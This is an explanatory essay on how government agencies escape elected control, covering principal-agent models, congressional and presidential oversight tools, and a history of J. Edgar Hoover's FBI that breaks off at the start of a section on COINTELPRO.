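# How government agencies have escaped elected control, and what AI staffing would change

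## What does it mean for an agency to escape elected control?

Government agencies are the departments, bureaus, commissions and services that carry out laws. They collect taxes, license drugs, build dams, inspect banks and spy on foreign governments. Their staff are not elected, but in a democracy they ought to take direction from someone who is. Political scientists describe this arrangement with two terms from economics. A principal delegates a task and has the right to direct it, as voters, legislatures, presidents and ministers do. An agent carries out the task, and in government the agent is usually an agency or its staff. An agency escapes elected control when its principals can no longer get it to do what they want or stop doing what they oppose.

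Any delegation involves some loss of control. Fukuyama (2023), in *In Defense of the Deep State*, points out that elected leaders cannot specify the thousands of decisions that keep a government running each day, and that few people would want politicians to certify drugs or schedule aircraft maintenance. Officials also tend to know more than the people who direct them, so in practice they often tell those people what to do. Fukuyama still reserves the large choices for elected leaders, such as how to divide money between defence and welfare, or whether to use military force. Most of the disputes are about decisions that fall between these large choices and routine administration.

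### The ordinary means of control

In the United States, the president and Congress use different tools to direct agencies. The president nominates agency heads and the Senate confirms them. Agencies whose leaders need Senate approval also seem to get more scrutiny from Congress. Feinstein (2019), in *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence*, found this pattern in data on committee oversight hearings.

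The president can also dismiss most agency heads at will. For decades, members of certain commissions were an exception. The law that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), an exception survives for agencies that exercise no executive power. Ordinary civil servants are much harder to dismiss, because procedural rules from the decades after the Second World War protect them.

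Congress's strongest tools are statutes. *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Stiff, 2023) sorts them into four groups: the agency's structure, its powers, the procedures it must follow, and its funding. An agency has no power to act until Congress grants it, and Congress can cancel a particular regulation by passing a resolution against it. But each of these steps needs the approval of both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A president who likes what an agency is doing can therefore protect it with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

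Congress can also act without passing a law. Committee subpoenas, Senate confirmation and impeachment have legal force, while a House resolution of inquiry relies on persuasion. Much of the day-to-day pressure is informal. The subcommittee that handles an agency's budget can threaten its future funding and cross-examine its director in public. According to LSU Law's *Congressional Supervision*, subcommittees have considerable leverage over individual officials because bad publicity at a hearing can end a career.

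Courts can review an agency's actions when somebody sues. Fukuyama lists four cases in which agencies arguably went beyond their statutes, and judges corrected the agency in three of them. In one, the Supreme Court struck down the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ban on evictions during the Covid epidemic, ruling that a public health statute gave the agency no control over rental housing. But a plaintiff has to know what the agency has done, which seriously limits the courts when an agency works in secret.

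In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the chain of command is shorter. The government stays in office only while a majority in parliament supports it. Each minister heads a department and answers to parliament for it, and the same majority passes the laws and approves spending. Most civil servants keep their posts when the government changes. Bersch and Fukuyama (2023), in *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, find that democracies combine the same basic instruments in different proportions: some rely on stronger review after the fact where the United States relies on procedures set in advance, and others use appointment and removal instead of both.

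The parliamentary version arguably gives tighter control. In *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that the United States weakens its control over agencies by splitting appointment, dismissal and lawmaking among different bodies. But a minister may depend on the department for nearly everything he or she knows about it. European governments have also given some work to bodies outside any minister's direct control, where the head may answer to a supervisory board over which the current government has little say.

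### Autonomy, and independence granted by law

The standard definition of agency autonomy comes from Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of three American departments from the Civil War to the 1920s. An agency is autonomous when it acts on its own wishes and politicians and organised interests defer to it, even though they would have preferred a different action or none. A fuller definition later in the book adds that these actions must form a sustained pattern that elected authorities, interest groups and courts will not check or reverse.

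Deferring is the most important idea here. Carpenter locates autonomy "less in fiat than in leverage". The agency seldom disobeys an order, because it has put elected officials in a position where they would lose too much by giving one. His opening example is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester, who in 1905 got Congress to move the national forests into his own department over the opposition of the Speaker of the House. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had never considered when it passed the act. The fees are better evidence of autonomy than the transfer, because Congress had voted for the transfer.

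Caughey and colleagues think Carpenter asks too much by requiring disagreement, since an agency would then lose its autonomy as soon as it persuaded its principals. They would call an agency autonomous if it forms its goals by its own process and has the capacity to carry them out, whether or not anybody objects. That may well be the better concept for comparing agencies across countries. But disagreement is essential to the question of elected control, because an agency that does what its principals want has not escaped them. Autonomy in this narrower sense is an agency's ability to act on its own preferences where its principals would have chosen otherwise, without anyone stopping it. This definition can, however, miss an agency that has itself shaped what its principals want.

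Autonomy is different from insulation, the independence that a legislature grants on purpose through fixed terms, limits on dismissal and similar rules. It also differs from discretion, the room for judgment that a statute leaves to whoever applies it. An agency can have either without much autonomy. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, and the FTC were the leading examples of insulated agencies in the early twentieth century, yet Carpenter finds that both did what the dominant coalitions in Congress wanted. Every year from 1926 to 1928, the railroad commission asked Congress to relieve it of planning railroad mergers. Pinchot, by contrast, ran a bureau inside an ordinary department and had no legal protection; President Taft dismissed him in 1910.

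Richardson (2022), in *An Agency's Path to Independence*, reached a similar result for more recent decades by comparing the formally independent FTC with two ordinary executive agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. The histories of the two executive agencies suggested that they had no less autonomy than the FTC. A master's thesis on three agencies is limited evidence on its own, but its findings are consistent with Carpenter's much larger body of evidence.

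Autonomy is also a matter of degree, and an agency may have a lot of it in one field and little in another. J. Edgar Hoover's Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the usual American example of an agency beyond control. Yet when Hoover proposed a worldwide intelligence service after the Second World War, the Truman administration swiftly turned him down (Blain 2021, *No Gestapo*).

### Three failures that look alike

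People say that an agency is "out of control" in at least three different situations.

In the first, the agency defies all its principals. The phrase "deep state" originally meant something close to this. Fukuyama writes that military and security agencies in Turkey and Egypt secretly manipulated the political system. Pure cases are probably uncommon in the United States, if only because an agency at odds with both the president and Congress has nobody left to defend its budget.

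An agency may instead serve one principal while hiding its actions from another. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly arranged arms sales to Iran and used some of the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua, whom Congress had barred the government from arming. The staff believed they were carrying out the president's policy, but they deceived Congress.

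An agency may also serve an outside client. Carpenter describes the nineteenth-century Interior Department, which paid pensions to Civil War veterans, as limited to doing what congressional Republicans and the veterans' own organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, wanted. Caughey and colleagues would not call an agency autonomous if it escaped Congress's control but came under an interest group's. This seems right, because the agency is still under someone else's control, though voters have lost control of it. The pension case also shows that control by a client can be hard to separate from elected control, because the veterans' organisation had allies among the elected politicians who oversaw the department.

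The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can aggravate another. Making it easier for the president to dismiss officials should help against an agency that defies everybody. If the agency is secretly serving the president, though, this does nothing for Congress and may make things worse by removing officials who would have objected. Stronger congressional committees could help in that case, but they could also increase an outside client's control over an agency if the committee members are the client's allies.

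### Why the diagnosis is hard

When a legislature holds no hearings on an agency for years, approves its budget with few questions and confirms its heads without debate, it may have lost control of the agency, or it may have no reason to intervene because the agency does what it wants. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran described this problem in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982). They argued that Congress reserves hearings and investigations as punishment for agencies that stray. If the threat works, Congress will rarely have to carry it out. A lack of visible oversight is therefore as consistent with congressional control as with the agency independence that critics took it to prove.

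Weingast and Moran tested the idea on the FTC, which in the 1970s had sued oil companies and cereal makers and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. By 1979 it had the reputation of a runaway agency. The Senate held hostile hearings that September, and over the next two years Congress halted the children's advertising rule and put new limits on the commission's powers. Weingast and Moran looked at the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC. Consumer activists had controlled it for a decade and pressed the commission to do more, and as late as 1977 Congress was complaining that the FTC moved too slowly. But the subcommittee's membership turned over that year, and only two of its six members had served on it the year before.

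They measured the change using the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to legislators. These ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979, the average rating fell from 46 to 38 for the whole Senate and from 57 to 26 for the subcommittee. The FTC's choice of cases had also followed the subcommittee in earlier years. From 1964 to 1976, the more liberal the subcommittee was, the larger the share of cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and the smaller the share under older statutes such as the textile labelling acts. On this reading, the FTC had followed one set of senators, and a new set arrived while its cases were still under way, so it had not escaped elected control.

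This is good evidence against the simple claim that the FTC was out of control, but weaker evidence about agencies in general. The FTC's cases were public, so the subcommittee could see what the agency was doing, whereas a committee that never questions a secret service may not know what the service does. The correlation also doesn't show who was leading whom. Michael Pertschuk, who became the commission's chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of its parent committee in the Senate and had drafted much of the law that the FTC enforced. The subcommittee was also well to the left of the Senate as a whole for most of the period. Weingast and Moran conclude that an agency can be faithful to its committee while the committee is unrepresentative of Congress. Such an agency may be under the committee's control but not under the control of Congress as a whole.

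To break the tie, it helps to know what the principals wanted before the agency acted, whether they knew what it was doing, and what happened when one of them tried to stop it. Carpenter's case for Pinchot is convincing partly because of the order of events. In 1903 Speaker Joseph Cannon denounced the forest transfer on the House floor, and members applauded him. Two years later, after Pinchot's campaign, some of the same members backed Pinchot. This kind of evidence is much harder to get for agencies that control their own records.

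### Seven sources of autonomy

Carpenter traces autonomy to an agency's reputation for unique ability and to its ties with many different groups. He left out the military and the State Department, however, because the president's constitutional authority is greater in foreign affairs, and an explanation built on foresters and postal officials can't cover everything that spies and police have done. Across the wider history, seven sources of autonomy recur:

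1. Secrecy and superior information. For about twenty years, until 1973, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) opened letters between Americans and people in the Soviet Union without telling Congress.
2. Leverage over politicians. Hoover kept files on the private lives of public figures, and many of them suspected it.
3. Outside supporters. More than a hundred organisations backed the 1906 food and drug law that Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, had promoted, and they later fought off attempts to restrict his bureau.
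4. Its own money. Robert Moses ran New York's Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority on tolls and bonds, with no need for a yearly grant from the city.
5. Long tenure or legal protection. Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, under eight presidents.
6. Principals who disagree with each other. The Army Corps of Engineers went on with dams and levees that presidents opposed, because congressional committees wanted them.
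7. Staff who obey internally and keep quiet. FBI agents ran a secret programme to disrupt political groups from 1956, and the public learned of it in 1971 only because burglars stole files from a field office.

Each of these weakens a particular means of control. Toll revenue makes budget cuts less effective, and legal protection does the same to the threat of dismissal. Secrecy weakens both hearings and courts, because they depend on someone outside the agency knowing what to ask about, and staff who stay silent keep outsiders from finding out. Disagreement among principals blocks new statutes. Outside supporters and compromising files leave the formal powers intact but make politicians afraid to use them, so an agency can look fully accountable under the formal rules and still do what it wants.

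## How do politicians control agencies, and when does theory predict failure?

Political scientists mostly study the control of agencies with principal-agent theory. Economists developed it in the 1970s for cases where one person acts for another and knows things the other doesn't, like a salesman working out of his employer's sight. The standard solution, according to *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989), is to tie the agent's pay to results and spend something on checking the work. Civil servants' pay depends little on results, so politicians have to rely more on checking and on punishments such as budget cuts, new laws and dismissals.

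Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, list the assumptions behind the standard principal-agent model. The agent's actions matter to the principal, who can see the results but can't observe the actions directly. The agent pursues its own interests, and both sides understand the rules and act rationally. A single, unified principal sets terms that the agent can take or leave. The assumptions about the principal fit government badly, and much of the later theory is an attempt to do without them.

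### A bureau that wants a bigger budget

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Department of Defense, argued that the agency sets the terms of its deal with the legislature. He assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get, because salary, prestige and patronage tend to grow with it. In his model, the agency is the only supplier of its service, and only the agency knows what the service costs. It therefore offers the legislature a total output for a total budget, and the legislature accepts if the package is worth at least its price.

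Suppose a highways bureau can build roads for $6 million a mile. The value of an extra mile starts at $10 million and falls steadily by $1 million per mile. The legislature would do best to stop at four miles, which are worth $32 million and cost $24 million, a gain of $8 million. The bureau instead offers eight miles for $48 million or no road at all. Eight miles are worth $48 million, so the legislature has no reason to refuse. The bureau's budget is double what it would be at four miles, and the legislature loses the $8 million gain.

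This result depends on a passive legislature. In later models, legislators expect the bureau to exaggerate and set up some monitoring. Even imperfect monitoring makes the bureau more honest, because it can't be sure of getting away with a false claim. The assumption that a bureau always wants more to do is also doubtful, since the Interstate Commerce Commission made yearly requests to give up planning railroad mergers.

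### When delegation pays

A simpler model shows why a legislature might knowingly give power to an agency that disagrees with it. The legislature wants an outcome of 0 on some scale. The outcome equals the policy plus a shock, which is everything the policymaker can't control, such as how fast a disease spreads. The shock is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and only the agency sees it before choosing a policy. The legislature's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and 0, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad.

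If the legislature decides for itself, its best policy is 0. The outcome then equals the shock, and the legislature's average loss is the average squared shock, 1/3. If it delegates to an agency that wants an outcome of d, the agency sees the shock, cancels it out and gets d every time, so the legislature loses d squared. Delegation is therefore better for the legislature when d squared is less than 1/3, or d is below about 0.58. If the shock could range from −2 to 2, the limit would double to about 1.15, so legislators who know less can rationally accept a more biased agency.

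As a middle course, the legislature can let the agency choose any policy up to a cap. With these numbers, the best cap is 1 minus d, and at every level of disagreement it serves the legislature better than giving the agency full discretion.

| Agency's bias (d) | Loss if the agency has a free hand | Loss with the best cap | Loss if the legislature decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
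| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a cap, some delegation is worthwhile until d reaches 1. Statutes that grant discretion within limits work roughly this way. But the legislature has to know how biased the agency is to set the cap, and it has to see the chosen policy to enforce it. With a secret service, it may not know the bias or see the policy.

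In this model, the legislature accepts in advance that it will lose some control by relying on an agency's knowledge. Delegation goes wrong when the agency's aims differ from the legislature's more than legislators believed, or come to differ more later, and nobody finds out.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators have limited time to find out what agencies are doing. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, through hearings, audits and field visits. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators step in only when somebody complains. They set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what the agency does, complain about it and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

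McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators should usually prefer fire alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time reviewing decisions that nobody objects to, and they can still miss the ones that people do object to. A fire alarm takes almost no effort from legislators until a constituent complains, and then they can earn that constituent's gratitude by helping. Critics who complained that Congress neglected oversight may have been looking only for patrols.

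Congress does patrol, however. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) say committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This oversight also seems to matter. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that it has a significant effect on agencies even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

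Alarms also work only if someone responds to them. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know much less about when individual legislators decide to intervene than about the procedures that invite them to. A legislator who corrects an agency bears the burden alone, while everyone who dislikes the agency's policy benefits. Each legislator therefore has some reason to leave the job to a colleague. McCubbins and colleagues also stress that an agency will take alarms seriously only if its overseers can undo what it did or punish it.

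### When the principals disagree

Politicians often can't control an agency, because undoing its decision by statute takes the agreement of several people who want different things. In a simple example, policy lies on a line from 0 to 10. Congress wants 3, the president wants 7, and they have compromised on a law that sets policy at 5. The agency wants 8.

Suppose the agency moves policy to 7 when it carries out the law. Congress would like to move it back, but the president has exactly what he wants and will veto any bill that changes it. The president couldn't reverse a move to 3 by statute either, because Congress would refuse to pass the bill. New legislation can't change a policy between 3 and 7, because any move would make either Congress or the president worse off.

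The agency shouldn't go all the way to 8, because both principals would then want a lower number. The president, whose ideal is 7, would accept anything above 6, and Congress would welcome any reduction. They would probably settle between 6 and 7, which is worse for the agency than stopping at 7.

If the principals want 2 and 9 instead, the safe range widens and the agency gets the 8 it wants. If they both want 5, there is no safe range, and both have reason to correct any departure from 5. An agency's freedom in this model depends on how far apart its principals' preferences are, and it can be large even when both know exactly what the agency is doing.

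McCubbins and colleagues also conclude that even when the principals correct an agency, they usually won't restore their original bargain. In the example, the law set policy at 5, but once the agency has moved it to 8, the president will veto anything below 6, because a veto now leaves policy at 8. They show the same effect with three legislators who vote by majority. After the agency departs from the bargain, a different pair can find a deal that both prefer to the new policy, and the coalition that passed the original law breaks up.

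These examples leave several things out. The possibility of a veto override narrows the safe range when Congress is nearly united. A court can order the agency back to 5 without a new statute if someone sues and the law is clear enough. The president may also be able to dismiss the agency's head. Where the agency settles at 7, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether it used the disagreement to get close to its own goal or just obeyed the president. The examples also describe a game played only once, while a real agency has to come back for its budget every year.

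### Rules set in advance

If politicians can't reliably correct an agency later, they have a reason to restrict it before it acts. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast made this case in a 1987 article on administrative procedures, the rules for how an agency makes decisions. The summary *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast* on Wikisum, an archive of anonymous graduate students' notes, quotes their hypothesis that much of administrative law exists for "helping elected politicians retain control of policymaking".

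Requiring an agency to announce a proposed rule and take comments gives affected groups time to complain before the agency changes the status quo. Requiring it to keep a written record gives courts something to review. Rules about who may take part in a proceeding and who has to prove what make some decisions harder for the agency to make than others. The groups and the courts do most of the enforcement, so the politicians who wrote the procedures don't have to follow the agency's work or even know about it. A successful lawsuit also avoids the problem of divided principals, since a judge doesn't need the president and Congress to agree.

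For example, in 1970 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency make air pollution rules with few procedural requirements, but the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required a fuller written record and a clearer account of the agency's intentions and reasons. Concerns about fairness and efficiency could also explain such changes. McCubbins and colleagues accept that legislators care about both, but argue that legislators also choose procedures to decide whose interests will count.

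This part of the theory has a mixed record. It implies that procedures should "stack the deck" in favour of the groups the law was meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested this on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays to doctors. The agency published its plans and took comments, and it responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to help. Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means, but the comment procedure seems to have helped the doctors who stood to lose, who probably had the stronger motive to use it.

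### The evidence on who controls whom

Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from these models. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two groups. One expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegation amounts to abdication. The other points to the large amount of oversight and assumes it is enough.

The best-known evidence for control comes from *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), in which Weingast and Moran found that the FTC's choice of cases was linked to the liberalism of its Senate subcommittee. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a smaller share of cases fell under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. The subcommittee chairman's own liberalism rating had an additional effect on cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act. Weingast and Moran also pointed out that most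 of the rules that angered Congress in 1979 had started in Congress or resulted from pressure by Congress.

The political scientist Terry Moe published the main critique of the "congressional dominance" argument in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, which warns that its anonymous notes may be inaccurate, he thought the argument showed how Congress could control an agency but not that it would. Members of Congress pursue votes, so they ignore most agencies that stray and respond only to those that attract public attention. It's also unclear whose wishes count as Congress's, since the committee, the full chamber and the majority party may want different things.

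Moe also doubted the tools Congress uses to control agencies. A budget cut is a poor way to punish an agency for enforcing a law too weakly, because it leaves the agency with even less money for enforcement. New legislation is so hard to pass that threatening it has little effect. The president chooses appointees, and the Senate generally accepts them.

Moe also told the history of the FTC differently. For years the commission had been a source of patronage jobs. After a critical report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed the patronage staff and turned the commission into an active defender of consumers. In Moe's account, Congress mostly went along, though many members resisted because they were losing jobs to hand out. He also argued at length that the statistical results were spurious.

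The statistics cover only thirteen years of one agency, which is a weak basis for a general theory. Congress passed the Truth-in-Lending Act in 1968, so the share of cases under it had to rise from zero during the period, whatever the subcommittee thought. The larger problem is that Nixon's chairmen and the consumer activists on the subcommittee were pushing in the same direction. When two principals agree, it's impossible to tell from an agency's record which of them was in charge. Many of the disputed rules started in Congress, which is better evidence for Weingast and Moran than the correlations are. That supports influence by Congress but doesn't exclude influence by the president.

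Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies from the late Carter administration into the early Reagan administration. They checked whether output shifted after politicians used a particular tool, such as a new appointment, a budget change or a reorganisation. All seven agencies responded. Appointments were the most important tool, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations.

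This is stronger evidence of control than the FTC study, because it covers more agencies and compares the tools directly. It also gives more credit to the president, who chooses the nominees, although Wood and Waterman treat appointment as a power he shares with Congress. But the election of 1980 brought an unusually sharp change of direction, and a president with less interest in regulation might have had less effect. The method also requires outputs that researchers can count over time. Secret operations produce no such public data, so control in these seven cases is little evidence of control over the most secretive agencies.

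An agency may respond to a new leader but not keep doing what the leader wants. In an earlier study of clean air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, Wood found that President Reagan's measures reduced regulation only "for a while", as Wikisum's *Wood* puts it. He concluded that the older view of agencies as independent and the newer view of them as controlled were both partly right.

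Wood and Waterman thought the next step was to find out which conditions help or limit control. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* reports that little progress followed, probably because researchers need data on many things at once, including an agency's expertise, outside support, clients and financial independence. That list overlaps heavily with the seven sources of autonomy. The theory has therefore been better tested on whether politicians can control agencies than on when they fail to.

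### Harm that nobody notices

A fire alarm works only if someone notices a harm, traces it to the agency, and has somewhere to complain, and the complaint then reaches a politician who is willing to act. The companies the FTC sued met every condition. They knew who was suing them and why, and they had lobbyists in Washington.

The people whose letters the CIA opened didn't meet even the first. A letter that arrived a little late looked like any other, so they had no reason to complain. Because the agency hadn't told Congress, legislators had no reason to ask. More complaint offices or stronger courts would have made little difference.

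The absence of complaints therefore means something different in each case. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an agency is breaking the law, and that nobody raises false alarms. If victims would notice and complain nine times out of ten, the legislator should lower that estimate to about 9 percent after hearing no complaints. If they would complain only one time in twenty, the legislator should lower it only to about 49 percent. Weingast and Moran's reading of a quiet Congress therefore applies less well to a secret service than to the FTC.

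Fire alarms can also fail without secrecy. A person who falls ill because an inspector skipped a factory may never find out why. When a decision does a little harm to each of millions of people, each may notice too little to complain. Fire alarms are therefore likely to give politicians a great deal of information about organised groups with large losses, but very little about everyone else.

Police-patrol oversight is the obvious alternative where victims can't complain, because auditors can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. But they need access to the files and some idea of which files exist, so an agency that controls both can pass an inspection without having changed anything.

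### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat an agency as a single person. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates studied the staff inside agencies, using data on federal employees, social workers and police officers. Officials work when they put effort into the principal's policy, shirk when they withhold effort out of laziness or disagreement, and sabotage when they put effort into undermining the policy. Brehm and Gates found that most officials worked hard, and that supervisors had only modest influence over how hard they worked. The officials' own beliefs and their colleagues' attitudes mattered more.

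If that is right, choosing whom to hire may give politicians more control than monitoring staff afterwards. This only partly fits Wood and Waterman's finding about appointments, since new leaders arrive quickly but most of the staff stay. It is also of limited reassurance, because hard-working officials who believe in an illegal programme will carry it out well, and their colleagues may share the belief.

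The models also treat the principals' wishes as fixed. Pinchot got his way over the national forests partly by changing what members of Congress wanted, but a model that starts with Congress at 3 and the agency at 8 can't represent an agency that persuades Congress to move to 6. The models don't easily accommodate a president who would rather not know what an agency is doing, so that he can deny responsibility later, because they count missing information as a loss to the principal.

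Finally, the theory assumes that the principal can punish the agent, by cutting a budget or dismissing an official, and that the agent can do nothing comparable in return. J. Edgar Hoover's files on public figures don't fit that assumption, because he could use them to threaten the politicians who oversaw him.

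## How did the FBI gain its autonomy under J. Edgar Hoover, and what limited it?

The FBI is both a federal police force and the domestic intelligence service of the United States. It belongs to the Department of Justice, so its director answers to the attorney general, who answers to the president. Congress never gave J. Edgar Hoover a fixed term or protected him from dismissal, so his autonomy was something he acquired himself.

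Historians disagree about how far Hoover escaped the control of the presidents he worked for. Stockham (2011), in *Lack of Oversight*, a history of the Bureau's relations with Congress, concludes that its officials "acted with impunity" because neither Congress nor the executive branch supervised them properly. Michael Mandelbaum, in *The Two Faces of J. Edgar Hoover*, a review in Persuasion of historian Beverly Gage's biography *G-Man*, accepts that Hoover won considerable autonomy but argues that he mostly did what his superiors wanted, including in some of his worst operations. Each view fits some episodes much better than others.

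Most of the evidence comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Its staff studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents on covert action alone and questioned many of the agents who had taken part in it.

### From Stone's limits to Roosevelt's requests

The Justice Department created the Bureau in 1908. Attorney General Charles Bonaparte assured Congress that he would receive daily summaries of what its agents were doing. In the Palmer Raids of 1919 and 1920, the department rounded up thousands of foreign-born radicals for deportation. Congressional committees held hearings on the abuses but passed no law to limit political surveillance.

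In 1924, the year he put Hoover in charge of the Bureau, Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone restricted it to investigating illegal conduct and told it to leave political opinions alone. He warned that a secret police could become a menace to free government. According to Stockham, members of Congress endorsed Stone's reforms because they thought better control inside the department would prevent further abuses. But the limit was only one official's instruction, so a later president or attorney general could relax it without asking Congress.

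In 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Hoover for intelligence on communist and fascist movements in the United States, and the Church Committee's *Book III* dates the Bureau's permanent domestic intelligence organisation from that year. In 1940 the White House sent Hoover the names of people who had telegraphed their opposition to Roosevelt's defence policy, for the Bureau's files. Also in 1940, Roosevelt authorised wiretaps without a court warrant in national security cases, despite a 1934 statute and court rulings against wiretapping. The attorney general had to approve each tap.

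These episodes support the view that Hoover served presidents, who gave him permission that the law did not. But nobody enforced the conditions attached to that permission. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes many cases in which the Bureau acted without the required prior approval and the attorney general consented only afterwards. Hidden microphones were under even less control. In 1954, within weeks of a Supreme Court decision that denounced the use of a microphone in a defendant's bedroom, Attorney General Herbert Brownell told Hoover that he didn't think the decision covered national security cases. He left the Bureau to its own "intelligent restraint", an arrangement that lasted until 1965.

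Hoover's clearest act of disobedience concerned a list of people the Bureau planned to arrest in a national emergency. In 1943 Attorney General Francis Biddle decided that the list was unreliable and had no legal justification, and ordered Hoover to abolish it. Hoover continued the list under a new name, the Security Index, and told his agents to keep it secret from outsiders.

At least 26,000 people were on the Bureau's detention list at one point, according to a Bureau memorandum of December 1954 cited by the Church Committee. By then, Hoover had political backing again, because Congress had passed an Emergency Detention Act in 1950. He had disobeyed one set of overseers long enough to find others who agreed with him, so the size of the list is weak evidence of his defiance of Biddle.

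### Admirers in Congress and the press

Hoover's reputation rested partly on real achievements. He hired agents with training in law or accounting, did not tolerate the corruption common in local police forces, and spread modern detection methods to police departments across the country. Mandelbaum, in Persuasion, credits Gage with showing that Hoover built this professional, nonpartisan agency while he ran political campaigns of doubtful legality. The two efforts conflicted in principle, but the agency's professional reputation probably helped the campaigns, because a damaging report about a public figure is more believable when it comes from an agency that seems nonpartisan.

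Hoover's fear of communism had some basis. He had access to decoded Soviet messages showing that a few American officials had spied for Moscow, but he could not reveal them to answer critics who said the charges were false. According to Mandelbaum, Gage says that Hoover exaggerated a real threat. Hoover also held the racial and social views of the segregated Washington where he grew up, and they shaped his idea of who was dangerous.

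The Bureau protected its public image. An internal memorandum described the chairman of a national magazine as "our good friend". Through him, the Bureau stopped an unfavourable article about one of its investigations, delayed another article and prevented one by Martin Luther King Jr. The former head of the Bureau's covert action unit recalled that people who met an agent socially in the 1950s would say they felt safe because the FBI was dealing with communism.

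Much of Congress felt the same way. Stockham quotes an earlier biography by Athan Theoharis and John Stuart Cox, which describes Hoover's appearances before the House Appropriations Committee as "extremely gala affairs". The committee was the body best placed to question the Bureau's spending, but its members praised Hoover, hurried his budget requests through, and kept from the public any information that conflicted with the Bureau's image.

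Stockham finds several reasons for this deference. Many members of Congress shared Hoover's politics, and others thought that supervising the Bureau was the attorney general's job. Voters admired the Bureau. Some committees also depended on its confidential files to expose alleged communists. The Bureau supplied these files on condition that their source stayed secret, and it cut off committees that revealed it. Members also feared that criticising Hoover would lead to questions about their own private or political lives.

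But Congress was not always a willing partner. Bureau officials misled it about the extent of their wiretapping, for example, or ignored rules it had set. Congress wanted an aggressive campaign against communism and got one, so it had not lost control of the Bureau's general direction, but it couldn't have consented to practices the Bureau hid from it. Congressional committees held hearings on wiretapping almost every year after the Second World War, but Congress didn't pass a significant law on it until the late 1960s. In the meantime, the Bureau largely made its own rules.

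### Favours and files

Hoover gave presidents information they had no proper way to get themselves. Truman received reports on labour unions' negotiating plans and journalists' publishing plans. Eisenhower received reports on social contacts that Eleanor Roosevelt and a Supreme Court justice had with foreign officials. The Kennedy administration had the Bureau wiretap a congressional staff member, a lobbyist and a Washington law firm. Johnson asked for checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election, and received reports from the Bureau's electronic surveillance on political activity at the Democratic convention. Nixon's wiretaps produced political and personal information unrelated to national security.

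The Church Committee found that every administration from Roosevelt's to Nixon's had permitted or encouraged the FBI to gather political intelligence. This finding is the best evidence that Hoover was a servant of presidents, but the work also gave him leverage over them. A president who had asked for political intelligence could not easily discipline Hoover, because Hoover knew about the request.

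In May 1964 Johnson indefinitely exempted Hoover from the rule that would have made him retire when he turned 70 the following January. The exemption preserved Hoover's long tenure, one of the sources of his autonomy, but it also made his job depend on the president's favour. A president who wanted to remove him only had to let the ordinary rule apply. Johnson and Nixon both chose to keep him.

It is much harder to establish how often Hoover used his files to threaten politicians. He kept some of the most sensitive material in his own office, and his secretary destroyed his personal files after his death. In 1975, a House subcommittee held hearings on the destruction. If politicians held back only because they suspected he had a file on them, there would be almost no written record of it.

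### COINTELPRO

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was the Bureau's name for five secret programmes to disrupt domestic political groups. The Bureau went beyond collecting information and took covert action to damage its targets, using methods it had learned in work against foreign spies.

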